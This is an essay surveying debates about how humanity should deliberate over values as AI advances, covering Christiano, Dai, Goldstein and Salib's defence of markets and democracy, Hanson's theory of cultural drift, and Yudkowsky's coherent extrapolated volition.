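Another difficulty is timing. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an even chance of ending up with 99 percent of the world's resources, leaving the other with 1 percent. Beforehand, both might gladly promise that the loser will get 20 percent, because the winner would hardly miss it. But if they negotiate at a comfortable pace while their AIs compete at full speed, the contest may be over before they sign, and the winner could then only lose by making the promise.

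If Alice and Bob rush to make a precise agreement, they might commit to something they would have rejected with more thought. Christiano instead suggests a minimal agreement that they can make quickly. They could promise not to learn the result until they have reached a better settlement. Or they could promise that, long after the contest, the winner will divide the resources according to an accurate prediction of what both would have agreed to if they had never learned who won.

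If Alice won without any agreement, she could still simulate the Bob who would have won in her place. If she does this carefully, she cannot be sure that she is the real winner and not a simulation that Bob is running to test how generous she would be. She and the simulated Bob could then negotiate as though neither knew who had won. Christiano calls these ideas weird and says he has no real story about how to cope with the problem. The first two ideas also need somebody to hold the winner to the promise.

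When a commenter asked how long biological humans could take to deliberate, Christiano's best guess was that many would finish at different times over years or decades, after others had quickly agreed that slow deliberators should not lose too much influence. He did not think even this outcome was especially likely. But it suggests that decoupling would require some of the same consent that is hard to get for a pause. The parties could keep competing, but they would have to agree on how to treat slow deliberators.

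### Winners and losers from decoupling

Christiano does not expect any version of the proposal to be politically neutral. Rules that limit persuasion would hurt people who have money for advertising or whose views sound best in heated arguments, so these people might use their advantages early to prevent the rules. Some people may also want competition to keep shaping values. For example, people who only want something from Earth to spread across the universe could expect competition to produce that result. People who favour a pause would conflict with people who favour decoupling, since many pauses would make AI or military strength less valuable and so change who holds power. Christiano has no remedy, and treats the lack of neutrality as a drawback of most attempts to improve the world.

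Perfect decoupling would also preserve the initial distribution of influence. A group that started with 1 percent of the assets, and had an AI as good as everyone else's, would still have 1 percent when it finished deliberating. People with no assets would have nothing for an AI to invest. Decoupling would protect deliberation from later competition, but each group's say in the outcome would still depend on how it had fared in earlier competition. A fairer starting point would require redistribution, which the people with the most to lose could block.

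### Competition as a check on bad thinking

Christiano's last concession is that competition currently limits the damage people do by thinking badly. If nobody's resources depend on how well they deliberate, a person who never thinks about how to use their fortune will still keep it. A community that reasons badly could direct vast resources to projects that nobody really likes. Given enough time, someone careless might build a misaligned AI or go insane. Competition would normally shift influence away from all of them, and Christiano admits he is often grateful for this.

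He would prefer to keep some of the discipline of competition without the fighting. Careful people could look for choices that would make them lose in open competition, then ask whether they still endorsed them. States could compete to be good places to live. Society could also restrict what people do with their influence until they had shown reasonable competence. These restrictions would be paternalistic, and somebody would have to set the test. Competition for residents is easier to accept, but it rewards whatever attracts residents, which may have little to do with how well those states reason about morality.

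In the comments, Dai asked whether competition might do much more than this. He suggested that people may have learned to deliberate as well as they do only because of competitive pressure, and that few may know how to do so without it. He guessed that people would lose more than half of the future's potential value by deliberating badly, for example by adopting a bad idea and having their AIs lock it in. Christiano guessed that they would lose about 10 percent to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 percent to "hard" ones. He thought competition might halve the easy losses but would do little to reduce most of the hard ones.

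Dai bases his estimate partly on his reading of history. He thinks today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or raise their living standards. He also cites what he saw in 2021, when people in local policy debates had begun to judge arguments by the speaker's race and sex. Several people close to him were certain that the 2020 American election had been stolen, and he could not talk them out of it. One of them, whom he had once trusted with much of his money, feared for Dai's life because Dai planned to get a COVID vaccine.

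Dai also argues that people hold beliefs partly to show others what kind of person they are, so standards of reasoning may drift as fashions in clothing do. New technology such as cable news and social media can also change those standards without anyone intending it. In the past, groups that happened on good standards could spread them by outcompeting others. If nobody wins or loses any more, Dai sees nothing that would reverse the drift. Hanson makes a similar argument about the values of whole cultures.

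Christiano bases his lower figures mainly on a lack of evidence for permanent decline. He sees little basis for thinking that people would reason worse in a world where everyone had secure property and a high quality of life. Many of the scenarios in which societies slide backwards seem to him to depend on threats of violence and insecure property. He considers whether communist China changed course only because it had failed to solve basic material problems, which would support Dai, but finds little evidence for this.

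Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline either. His recent examples support his worry about drift better than his suggestion that competition corrects it, because they come from a country where parties and media companies were competing intensely. That competition did not prevent the decline he describes and may have contributed to it, though other kinds of competition might correct drift. But Christiano's prosperous and secure world has no close precedent, so the absence of known failures there is weak evidence that people would deliberate well in it.

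Christiano's numbers imply that removing competitive discipline would reduce the future's value by about five percent, which is half of the easy losses. Decoupling would be worthwhile if competition would otherwise cause a larger loss by distorting people's values. Christiano believes it would, but he gives no figure for the distortion. Dai's estimate cannot settle the comparison by itself, because he does not say how much of the loss competition would prevent. If competition would prevent most of it, people should be reluctant to decouple. But if people would deliberate just as badly under competition, his estimate is a reason to improve deliberation and has little bearing on whether to insulate it.

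Christiano and Dai both consider lock-in important. Christiano attributes most of the easy losses to people's ability to make a poor view permanent, and he would restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible. He considers the loss of value from bad deliberation about as important a problem as AI alignment, and guessed in 2021 that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment. Dai suggested then that enforceable standards for honest argument might be enough to avoid the worst losses, even if nobody solved the deeper problem of how philosophical reasoning ought to work. In later comments on viatopia, he was less hopeful, and thought people would need at least a breakthrough on that problem convincing enough that everyone came to accept the same method of reflection.

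## The case for keeping markets and democracy

Dai's suspicion that competition keeps people's reasoning honest has a political counterpart in the work of the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib. They think that liberal societies already have the means to find better futures, and that humanity needs neither a pause nor a separate place for deliberation. Their *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026) is the fullest statement of this view. They define liberalism as market economies under democratic government, and would keep both through the arrival of advanced AI and the settlement of space.

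Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real trends in early industrial capitalism, such as downward pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, and projected them forward to a crisis. Wages then rose, and democracies built welfare states. Nobody in a nineteenth-century mining town could have guessed that people would one day operate ultrasound machines for a living. Goldstein and Salib conclude that people should choose institutions that are good at discovering solutions, even when nobody yet knows what those solutions will be.

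In an interview with Forethought, Goldstein and Salib said their "null hypothesis" was that today's institutions may already hold most of the answers. No detailed written reply to the paper seems to have appeared by early October 2026, so several of the objections below come from people writing about other subjects.

### Old arguments under new conditions

Goldstein and Salib take the standard arguments for markets and democracy, identify the conditions each one depends on, and ask whether AI, explosive growth or space settlement would remove those conditions. Economists have long argued, for example, that central planners fail because the information they need is scattered among millions of people. An AI could process far more data than any Soviet ministry, but Friedrich Hayek argued that much of this information is tacit. A tenant may not know how much she would pay for a shorter commute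 until she has to choose between two flats at different rents. A planner with a better computer would still lack that information, so Goldstein and Salib think the argument still holds.

They apply the same test to seven other arguments, with these results:

| Argument | Condition it depends on | Their verdict for the far future |
|---|---|---|
| Prices gather information | Knowledge is scattered and often tacit | Holds |
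| Markets allocate goods efficiently | No serious market failure | Probably stronger, because AI makes deals cheaper to strike and check |
| Markets reward innovation | There is something left to discover | Holds unless ideas run out |
| Majority votes pool knowledge | Each voter does better than chance | Weaker, because technology will make individual predictions accurate |
| Leaders provide public goods | They need the support of a large share of the public | Holds |
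| The vote makes promises to the poor credible | The poor could otherwise revolt | Uncertain, but stronger if weapons become cheap |
| Elections remove bad rulers and policies | Nobody knows the best policy beforehand | Stronger |
| Democracy lets people with different values compromise | People disagree reasonably | Stronger, because future minds may differ more |

Goldstein and Salib's treatment of space bears on Ord's wish to postpone settling it. MacAskill worries that whoever reaches resources in space first will hold them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous head starts in oil and steel, yet neither man's company dominates its world market today. They argue that owners can sell to someone with a better use for the resource, and that hoarding gives others a reason to invent a substitute. They therefore prefer clear, medium-sized property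 rights, even if assigned on a first-come basis, to common ownership or equal shares.

If Goldstein and Salib are right, the first allocation of space is easier to undo than Ord and MacAskill fear. But first owners who sell their space keep the money, and the influence that comes with it. Goldstein and Salib accept that if bargaining became almost free, the main question left about allocation would be who starts with what. Democracies could tax the first owners, provided they could still enforce the tax.

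### Reflection inside ordinary politics

MacAskill has suggested that people might avoid learning moral truths that conflict with what they already want. Goldstein and Salib answer that, over time, people who remain open to argument should have more influence than those who avoid it. A visionary who retreats to the desert to protect his beliefs may die there without followers. An evangelist who talks to everyone can win converts, though in each conversation he risks hearing something that changes his own mind.

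Goldstein and Salib find similar mechanisms in the work of three philosophers. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a suppressed opinion may be true, and that people who never have to defend a true one forget the reasons for it. John Dewey, in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), thought the public most needed better methods of debate and persuasion. Jürgen Habermas thought citizens should justify laws to each other in public. Goldstein and Salib take from all three the idea that people in a liberal democracy have to face and contest other people's values to get anything done. On this account, collective moral deliberation is already under way in parliaments, courts and newspapers.

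Goldstein and Salib themselves say that this argument depends on open exchange favouring true ideas over ideas that merely spread well, but they offer no evidence that it does. The evangelist's advantage would be just as great if his message were false but appealing, and Christiano's fear about competition was that people take up whichever ideologies spread most easily. Habermas is also awkward to cite in support, because he thought that public relations and money had badly damaged the public debate of his own time.

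People in a democracy can also pass laws without anyone changing their mind. A party that wants to cap automation can trade votes with a party that wants higher farm subsidies, and both can get their laws passed. That is a good result for peaceful compromise, which is the stronger half of Goldstein and Salib's case on pluralism, but it doesn't improve anyone's values. Elections and markets are also competitions, and who wins the argument depends partly on who has more voters or more money. Ordinary politics therefore does not insulate deliberation in the sense used here, though Goldstein and Salib would say that it doesn't need to.

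Goldstein and Salib don't think the case for liberalism rests heavily on moral progress, since markets can raise welfare even when everyone in them is selfish. They explicitly disagree with Carlsmith, who assumes that a good future needs at least some powerful people who are trying to make things good.

Goldstein and Salib treat welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. Under certain conditions, competitive markets produce a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can get more of what they want without someone else getting less. Many terrible arrangements meet that standard. A slave economy can be Pareto efficient, because freeing the slaves without compensating their owners would leave the owners worse off. Goldstein and Salib would correct unjust distributions through democratic politics, but voters would then have to decide whose preferences count, a moral question that past electorates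 answered badly. They acknowledge that an efficient market could drift away from welfare if welfare consists of something else, such as pleasure or friendship, and that bad values would be more worrying if they became permanent.

Future people are also affected, but Barrett and Schmidt point out in *Longtermist political philosophy* that they cannot take part in politics or markets. Goldstein and Salib hope that much longer lives will help, since someone who expects to live for thousands of years has selfish reasons to look after the distant future. They concede that such a person would often prefer private investments, which do nothing for future people. Future people would gain mainly from things that everybody can use, such as new technology.

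### The growth dilemma

Goldstein and Salib call the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal" because it sounds liberal in the abstract but could require illiberal policies in practice. Their main reason is economic growth. At 3 percent a year, an economy becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years, which transforms how people live. A society that wanted to spend two centuries preparing for that change would have to block even modest growth in the meantime, by stopping people from doing things that liberal societies normally allow.

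The problem gets worse over the longer periods that some advocates have in mind. Over 10,000 years, growth of only 0.1 percent a year would multiply an economy about 22,000 times. Faster growth makes even short periods difficult, since at 30 percent a year the 360-fold increase would take about 22 years.

However, the size of an economy is a poor measure of how much people can still undo, since a country can become much richer and still be able to repeal its laws. Ord would delay only radical technologies and choices. *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism* likewise describes advocates of the long reflection as holding back technological human enhancement and large-scale space settlement. Under either version, people could still open shops and build better trains. Goldstein and Salib ask whether a long reflection would also need a ban on AI development. The dilemma is harder to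 escape here, because if AI became the main source of growth, a ban on the most powerful systems would give up most of that growth, even if it left every other industry alone.

A liberal could still support such a ban. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt defends a freedom-based long-term liberalism and argues that it plausibly justifies some limits on people alive now to protect the freedom of future people, as in climate policy. A limit on a few dangerous activities fits that description, but a cap on growth in general would be much harder to justify.

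Goldstein and Salib also consider a friendlier reading, in which liberal societies have been carrying out a long reflection for centuries. They then ask what new process its advocates are proposing. Ord would point to his limits on radical technologies. A legislature could pass these by ordinary means, so on this reading the two sides disagree mainly about whether legislatures will act in time. If an AI did the reflecting instead, people would also have to decide whether its verdict bound them.

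### A certain 45 percent

Goldstein and Salib think that viatopia might have a similar problem. MacAskill formally defines it as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib imagine two strategies. In the first, a small group with good morals seizes power, ends democracy and steers society indefinitely. This has a 20 percent chance of producing a society worth 50 percent of the maximum. In the second, society keeps its markets and democracy and is certain to reach 45 percent.

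If failure is worth nothing, the expected values are

$$0.2 \times 50\% = 10\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 \times 45\% = 45\%$$

The liberal strategy is far better on average, but only the coup has any chance of producing a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib say they are not certain which strategy a supporter of viatopia should choose, or whether the answer would change if the liberal strategy guaranteed only 15 percent.

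MacAskill's definition covers which societies qualify as viatopia and leaves open how to choose under risk, so the example is a good objection to the rule "maximize the chance of reaching viatopia" but not to the definition. His other work points toward the liberal strategy. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse use gambles to define how much better one future is than another. One future is more than twice as good as a second if a coin toss between the first and near-term extinction is better than getting the second for certain. On that scale, a guaranteed 45 percent of the best future's value is as good as a 45 percent chance of the best future, while the coup is as good as a 10 percent chance of it. Anyone who preferred the coup would be rejecting the scale that defines "50 percent". In *Against Maxipok* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi also criticize a similar rule, which gives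 overriding priority to the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They object that it assumes futures are either nearly the best possible or nearly worthless.

The coup also conflicts with MacAskill's objection to utopian plans, which he repeats in the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. A small group that steered society indefinitely would make its own best guesses permanent. But Forethought describes his list of conditions as an illustration rather than a definition, so a society could in principle violate several of them and still qualify on expected value.

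The argument's dependence on the 45 percent is more troubling for both sides. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill suggests that if humanity survives this century, it should expect a future less than 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. Suppose the liberal strategy guaranteed 8 percent. The coup, at 10 percent, would then have the higher expected value, and Goldstein and Salib say they want whichever institutions are likely to produce the most value. To reject the coup, they would have to dispute its numbers. They would have good grounds, since people skilled at seizing power seldom have unusually good morals, and a failed attempt could leave behind a dictatorship worse than nothing. But the argument for liberalism would then depend mainly on how real coups and democracies perform, and only slightly on the comparison of thresholds.

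### Adapting in time

The history of liberal adaptation is important evidence, but Goldstein and Salib's main example compares wages in Marx's day with wages about a century and a half later. The 80,000 Hours interview *Will MacAskill century in a decade navigating intelligence explosion* is about the possibility that AI will compress a hundred years of change into ten. Democracies correct errors partly through elections, which happen at a fixed pace. If a country votes every four years and grows at 3 percent a year, its economy expands by about 13 percent between elections. At 30 percent a year, it nearly triples. Voters need only notice that things are going badly, but by then the damage could be much greater than in the past.

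Liberal democracies have arguably struggled even at the slower pace. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose work with James Robinson is the basis of the argument about credible promises to the poor, says in Persuasion's *Daron Acemoglu on Why Liberalism Became a Victim of Its Own Success* that liberal democracy failed to adjust when the industrial era ended. In Mounk's *Martin Wolf on Democratic Capitalism After Trump*, Wolf, a commentator at the *Financial Times*, says he thinks democracy and capitalism were reconciled after the Second World War largely because industrial workers were educated, organized and powerful, and that this basis is now weakening. If he is right, the institutions that prevented what Marx predicted relied on workers' bargaining power, which advanced AI could reduce much further.

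Goldstein and Salib reply to such fears of disempowerment mainly by pointing to the vote. They rely on selectorate theory, which explains policy by the number of people a leader must satisfy to stay in office. A dictator who needs a few hundred generals and officials can pay them off with houses and cars. A president who needs half the electorate cannot afford that and will find it cheaper to build roads and fund schools. They see no obvious reason for this to change in the far future.

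In their interview, however, Goldstein and Salib discussed why advanced AI could make autocracy more competitive. A ruler with loyal AI soldiers and bureaucrats might not need any human supporters. The theory would then predict that the ruler spends very little on anyone else. A democracy can pass laws to keep its own leaders from acquiring such a force, but those laws don't bind rival countries. If autocracies gained influence faster, a democracy could fall behind even with good institutions at home.

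Cheaper transactions may also have drawbacks. Goldstein and Salib expect them to bring markets closer to the textbook ideal. In an interview with Forethought, the economist Sam Hammond discusses how they could also push people toward private alternatives to government functions, and how floods of automated filings could overwhelm courts and regulators, which Goldstein and Salib rely on to correct market failures.

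### Votes for AI systems

Goldstein and Salib accept that some present institutions, such as voting, may need radical changes. People can copy AI systems cheaply and tune their preferences, so giving each AI one vote would let whoever bought the most computing power buy the election. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that only do an owner's bidding, since those votes would duplicate the owner's. For AIs with goals of their own, the law could cap their combined share of the vote, limit how fast they reproduce, or require that copies vary randomly in ideology. Many of these rules would probably have to go into a constitution, so that an ordinary majority could not change them.

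How many votes AIs should have, if any, depends partly on whether they have wellbeing that matters morally, which Goldstein and Salib leave open. Trial and error is a risky way to decide, because a society can hardly ever take the vote away from people who have it. Goldstein and Salib's argument about credible promises relies on the same fact. A country that gave AIs too many votes would need their consent to correct the mistake, and AIs wrongly given none could not vote for a correction. Citizens would therefore need to think unusually carefully about this before the first election in which AIs could vote. Liberal societies have often settled such basic rules at constitutional conventions, and the convention MacAskill proposes already has the rights of digital minds on its agenda.

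## The case that values need competition

Goldstein and Salib defend competition because it helps people get what they want. Robin Hanson thinks people also need it to keep their values from going wrong. He first attacked the long reflection in 2021 and has since developed a theory of how cultures decay without rivals.

### Hanson's objection to the long reflection

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, starts by noting that irreversible change is common. Within a few decades, many small choices in the same direction add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. If every family buys a car and moves a little further out, after forty years the country has suburbs that it could remove only by rebuilding its cities.

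A ban on irreversible change would have to cover choices like these. Governments need to control only a few exceptional activities to prevent nuclear war or a pandemic, but they would have to control nearly everything to prevent all change that is hard to reverse for centuries. Ord had hoped that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough, but Hanson thinks that coordination on this scale should be called "world government".

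He also expects the regime to reshape the values that people had set out to examine. They would get used to a static world of debate about values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to stop, and it might continue forever.

Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few limited areas for limited times, to think longer about especially important actions. Ord's current proposal to delay only radical technologies is limited in area, but his ideal of thousands of years is hardly a limited time. Some defenders suggest that a reflection could permit any change that is reversible in principle. Hanson answers that, given enough effort and coordination, almost anything short of extinction is reversible, so someone would have to decide how difficult a reversal must be before a change counts as irreversible.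 His essay makes a strong case against a general freeze, but only his worries about duration and the veto apply to postponing a short list of technologies.

### Cultural drift

Hanson's later argument, set out in *Our Big Oops* (2025) and in an interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, would apply even if nobody attempted a long reflection. He argues that humans outdid other animals because they copy each other's behaviour, and groups with useful habits grew while groups with harmful ones shrank. An older form of the idea is Friedrich Hayek's theory that morals, customs and laws arose through variation, competition and selection. Whitman writes in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems* that few of Hayek's doctrines drew as much criticism.

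Hanson distinguishes evolution within a culture from evolution among cultures. One person can try a new tool or recipe alone, and others can copy it if it works. But one person cannot change what a society counts as a good marriage, or a law that almost every country shares. His example of such a law is the ban on paid organ donation, a practice he says only Iran permits. People can test such norms and laws only if whole societies differ in them and some of those societies do better.

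Hanson compares this process to driving. A driver stays on the road if the car is slow enough, the bends are gentle enough and the steering works. Similarly, cultures stay adaptive, meaning able to sustain and reproduce themselves, if four conditions are good enough. Hanson thinks all four have worsened since 1700.

| Condition | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A hundred or two national cultures, under a single elite culture |
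| Selection | War, famine and disease often destroyed cultures that went wrong | Cultures rarely die, and differences in fertility take centuries to matter |
| Change in surroundings | The world economy doubled in roughly a thousand years | It doubles in less than twenty |
| Change from within | People tried to live as their parents had | Activists and youth movements win admiration by changing norms |

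A simple calculation shows why variety matters. If each of *n* independent cultures has a probability *p* of hitting on a norm that suits new conditions, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is one in a thousand, at least one of 100,000 cultures is practically certain to succeed. The probability falls to about 14 percent with 150 cultures, and to one in a thousand with a single world culture. Real cultures copy each other, so they are less independent than this calculation assumes, and people who reason about a problem may do better than chance.

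Hanson calls the result cultural drift. Some norms change at random, while others slide back toward older human inclinations that farming societies had suppressed. He doubts that people share stable values, and in *Staying Like Foragers* (2026) he describes the opposing view, that people must use norms and governance to keep competition from undermining such values. *The Modern Mind's Fatal Flaw* describes modern people's goals as "broken and fast decaying".

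That essay also gives his best reason to distrust a long reflection. Every organism, firm and government so far has decayed, and the only remedy anyone has seen is for fresher versions to replace them. A global body that supervised humanity's deliberation would have no rivals to replace it. Of the factors on Hanson's own list, though, a pause would worsen only variety and selection. It would slow the change in people's surroundings, and might also slow change from within.

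### Fertility and the other evidence

Falling fertility is Hanson's main evidence. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, he argues that healthy species do not decline in times of plenty, peace and health. Annual births peaked in 2016, according to *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, and he expects the world's population to start falling in about thirty years. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis finding that humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself, for the first time.

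The decline in fertility is real, but it has other possible causes. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, describes research with Patrick Norrick that attributes it to modernity, which makes childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive. Hanson himself lists nine ways old habits may misfire under new conditions. Pensions, for example, remove the need for children to support their parents in old age. His theory also depends on the claim that healthier cultural evolution would have corrected such habits sooner.

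His only number for that claim comes from asking five language models how much faster correction would once have been. Their median estimate was about 5.5 times, which means a correction that once took 50 years would now take 275. A norm that wanders at random would stray about 2.3 times as far in the longer period, and one that moves steadily in one direction would go 5.5 times as far. The models' estimates are guesses, so they don't show that correction has slowed at all.

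Hanson also points to growing mental illness, drug addiction and legal complexity. Each has many possible causes, and he mentions them more as symptoms than as tests of the theory. His comparison with business is more useful. He says industries with many small firms innovate more overall than those with a few large ones, even though ideas spread more easily within a large firm. That supports the value of variety, but firms have profits to show which are doing better.

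Robin Hanson expects insular religious groups to replace today's civilization, much as Christians took over the Roman Empire. The Amish number about 400,000 and double every twenty years. If each generation kept the same habits, they would reach about 410 million in two centuries and 6.6 billion in 280 years. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* thought they might instead split, with liberal branches becoming the majority.

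Hanson's forecast that innovation will stop is weaker. It rests on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic essay by his interviewer, notes that Charles Jones, whose model Hanson cites, wrote that his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd, who studies cultural evolution, thinks universities and other specialized institutions have made innovation less dependent on population. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but doubts it will arrive within the 50 to 100 years he thinks remain. The interviewer finds that quite pessimistic given recent progress in AI.

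### From blind selection to deliberate steering

In *The End Of Culture*, Hanson proposes "deliberate steering". He does not want famine and war to return, and he sets aside both social collapse and splitting the world into insular groups. Steering would require people to learn how cultures change, build governments that reliably achieve the goals they are given, and value adaptation more than they do now. He considers the last requirement the hardest.

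*Four Culture Fixes* describes four options in more detail. One is to found insular communities with high birth rates that keep some of the best of modern culture. Another is to let profit-seeking firms run far more of life, including government, and pay parents to raise profitable children. A group could also set up a market where people trade on how successful it will be in a century or two, and reward or dismiss its leaders as the price rises or falls. Since few people care about adaptation for its own sake, a large group might instead choose a goal that a collapse would delay, such as having a million people living in space.

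*Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture* reviews earlier writers who wanted people to direct their own cultural evolution. The psychologist B.F. Skinner saw that the designers of a culture would themselves need controlling, but neither he nor the others explained how to stop leaders from serving themselves. Hanson thinks his markets would prevent this. They might discipline leaders once a group had agreed on its goal, but its members would first have to persuade each other to adopt it. Hanson's remedy therefore depends on some of the collective deliberation about values that his theory gives people reason to distrust.

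He has also suggested that drift may be less severe than his summaries imply. *Cultural Scope* observes that modern societies let people vary most technology and business practices, so the largest cultures now settle fewer aspects of life. He would like them to settle even fewer. This remedy is much easier to combine with deliberation, since people could see several versions of a norm in practice before arguing about it.

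### Spreading and being good

Selection favours whatever spreads, whether or not people want it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that agriculture arose through competitive pressure without anyone choosing it. A future shaped the same way could be one that almost no one would have picked.

Competition can also destroy the variety that Hanson values. Tan (2026) argues in *The sterile society* that competitors optimize for simple proxies of their goals, which removes the variation needed for long-term adaptation. The article is a perspective piece and does not test this claim, but Hanson's account of history contains a possible example. He says governments built nations by forcing peasants to share a language and a market, and his interviewer suggests that other states then copied Britain because they feared losing to it. If so, competition among states helped produce the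 monoculture that Hanson blames for drift.

Hanson answers that survival is necessary for anything else. "Maladaptive lineages go away", so people who love democracy or open inquiry must combine those values with habits that let their supporters survive. This is a good argument, but it doesn't imply that whatever survives is worth having.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose standpoint drift is a problem, since selection has worked as it should if the Amish replace a culture that has too few children. Hanson replied in the comments that people value things about their own culture that its replacement would destroy. He fears most for open intellectual inquiry, but that is a value of the present culture, and he has said that such values are decaying. His interviewer noticed a circularity, because the wish to protect some values from selection seems to be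 part of what Hanson thinks is causing the problem.

Some defenders of the long reflection suspect that Hanson simply wants a different future. His book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of emulated human minds that many readers find dystopian. Hanson has replied that that world probably contains more of what he values than today's does. In the interview he says his first priority would be the survival of some descendants, including AI, and that he would then try to save the few things he cares about most. Someone who wants to preserve more of today's values, or to find better ones, can therefore accept his account of drift but reject his remedies.

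Deliberation might also supply its own variation and testing. A commenter on *The Modern Mind's Fatal Flaw* argued that people can notice conflicts among their goals and revise them until further thought changes nothing, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. This tests whether goals fit together, but a community can hold a coherent set of terrible goals. Separate communities could add a practical test by living under different rules and comparing results. In the automation example, several regions could adopt different caps, and their residents could report what life without paid work was like. But each region's residents might come to like what they were used to, which is Hanson's worry about the long reflection on a smaller scale. His point about variety is therefore a good reason to prefer many deliberating groups to a single global one.

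### Errors of fact and errors of value

The claim that competition corrects people's mistakes can refer to errors of fact or errors of value. Dai's doubt about deliberation without competition involves both, since a false belief about an election is an error of fact and a bad idea that people lock in may be an error of value.

Suppose two coastal towns disagree about how high floods will rise. The town that builds too low loses its houses, and its neighbours copy the town that built higher. Competition corrects the error only if the towns act on different beliefs, the mistaken town suffers the consequences soon enough, and others can tell why it failed. If a severe flood comes once in 500 years, or a national fund pays for the damage, the town that built too low may outgrow its rival. Competition also cannot correct a mistake that kills everyone. And some false beliefs help their holders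 win, as when soldiers fight harder because they think they cannot lose.

Suppose one country bans child labour and loses business to another that allows it. If the first country repeals its ban, competition has changed its policy, and perhaps eventually its values. But this shows only that the ban was expensive. Anyone who calls the change a correction must also believe that values that win in competition tend to be better.

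One way to defend that belief is to make survival the final test of ethics, as the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed in one of the books Hanson reviews, but this would make any successful conqueror right. A more plausible defence is that bad values weaken a society, because people who are treated unjustly resist, leave or keep their ideas to themselves. Hanson's account of liberalism partly supports this. He thinks liberalism spread because the most successful societies were liberal and others feared being left behind. But he expects it to retreat once innovation stops and freedom no longer brings an advantage. If he is right, competition would eventually remove the open inquiry he most wants to keep.

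Hanson's case is therefore much stronger for facts than for values. Whether a way of life can sustain itself is a factual question, and people deliberating about their values need an answer to it. His markets might help even those who reject his goal. A country considering a cap on automation could ask traders to predict its income and population in fifty years with and without the cap. Traders who spotted an error could profit as the price moved, without waiting fifty years. Citizens would still have to decide how much income they were willing to give up for the cap.

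## The proposal to hand moral reflection to AI systems

Hanson's markets would leave citizens to decide what they want, but some writers would give much of that task to AI systems. The best-known early version of this proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which he asked what goal people should give a superintelligent AI if they ever learned how to give it one.

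### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. The AI would model people's minds and work out what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the AI should leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

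The results may be unpredictable, which Yudkowsky calls "spread", or self-contradictory, which he calls "muddle". He uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would agree as soon as he heard the explanation if the distance were short, but would find his own volition incomprehensible if it were long.

"Coherent" means that many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a firm, clear preference held by 10 percent of people could cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need only modest agreement to prevent a specific disaster, but a great deal to steer humanity into a specific future. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can follow today, the AI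 should stop anyone from destroying the world's cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill people's lives with them.

He meant all this as a starting procedure. The AI would first work out what procedure people would want on reflection, and could then replace itself with that procedure. Two days after writing the essay, he called it obsolete because he had confused the starting procedure with a description of a good place to live. He moved most of the rules about coherence to the description, since a demand for broad agreement might prevent people from ever adopting better rules.

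LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal, one of which is that human values may not converge. Yudkowsky expected some convergence, because many disagreements come from factual mistakes or from impulses people would rather not have. He also thought hatreds between groups tend to cancel out, while goodwill adds up. But he accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent. The programmers could then try extrapolating further or in a different order. If that also failed, the system should shut down rather than force an answer.

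People's extrapolated values could also converge on a bad outcome. Yudkowsky considers a world where 80 percent of people remain selfish even after extrapolation and vote to exclude the other 20 percent. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone. At most, he would appoint a "Last Judge" who could only approve or veto the outcome. A minority would therefore depend on the majority's extrapolated values and the Last Judge's veto for protection.

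### The case for handing off

Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, makes two separable claims. The first is that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. The second is that these systems should change their values in response to moral argument.

In a shorter 2026 essay, *For A Deep Reflection*, he accepts Ord's case for reflecting before humanity settles space, but thinks the reflection could be quick. Once AI can do intellectual work cheaply, a few years of AI-assisted reflection might achieve more than people could in a thousand years. Christiano, by contrast, would let people think at their own pace while AIs compete on their behalf.

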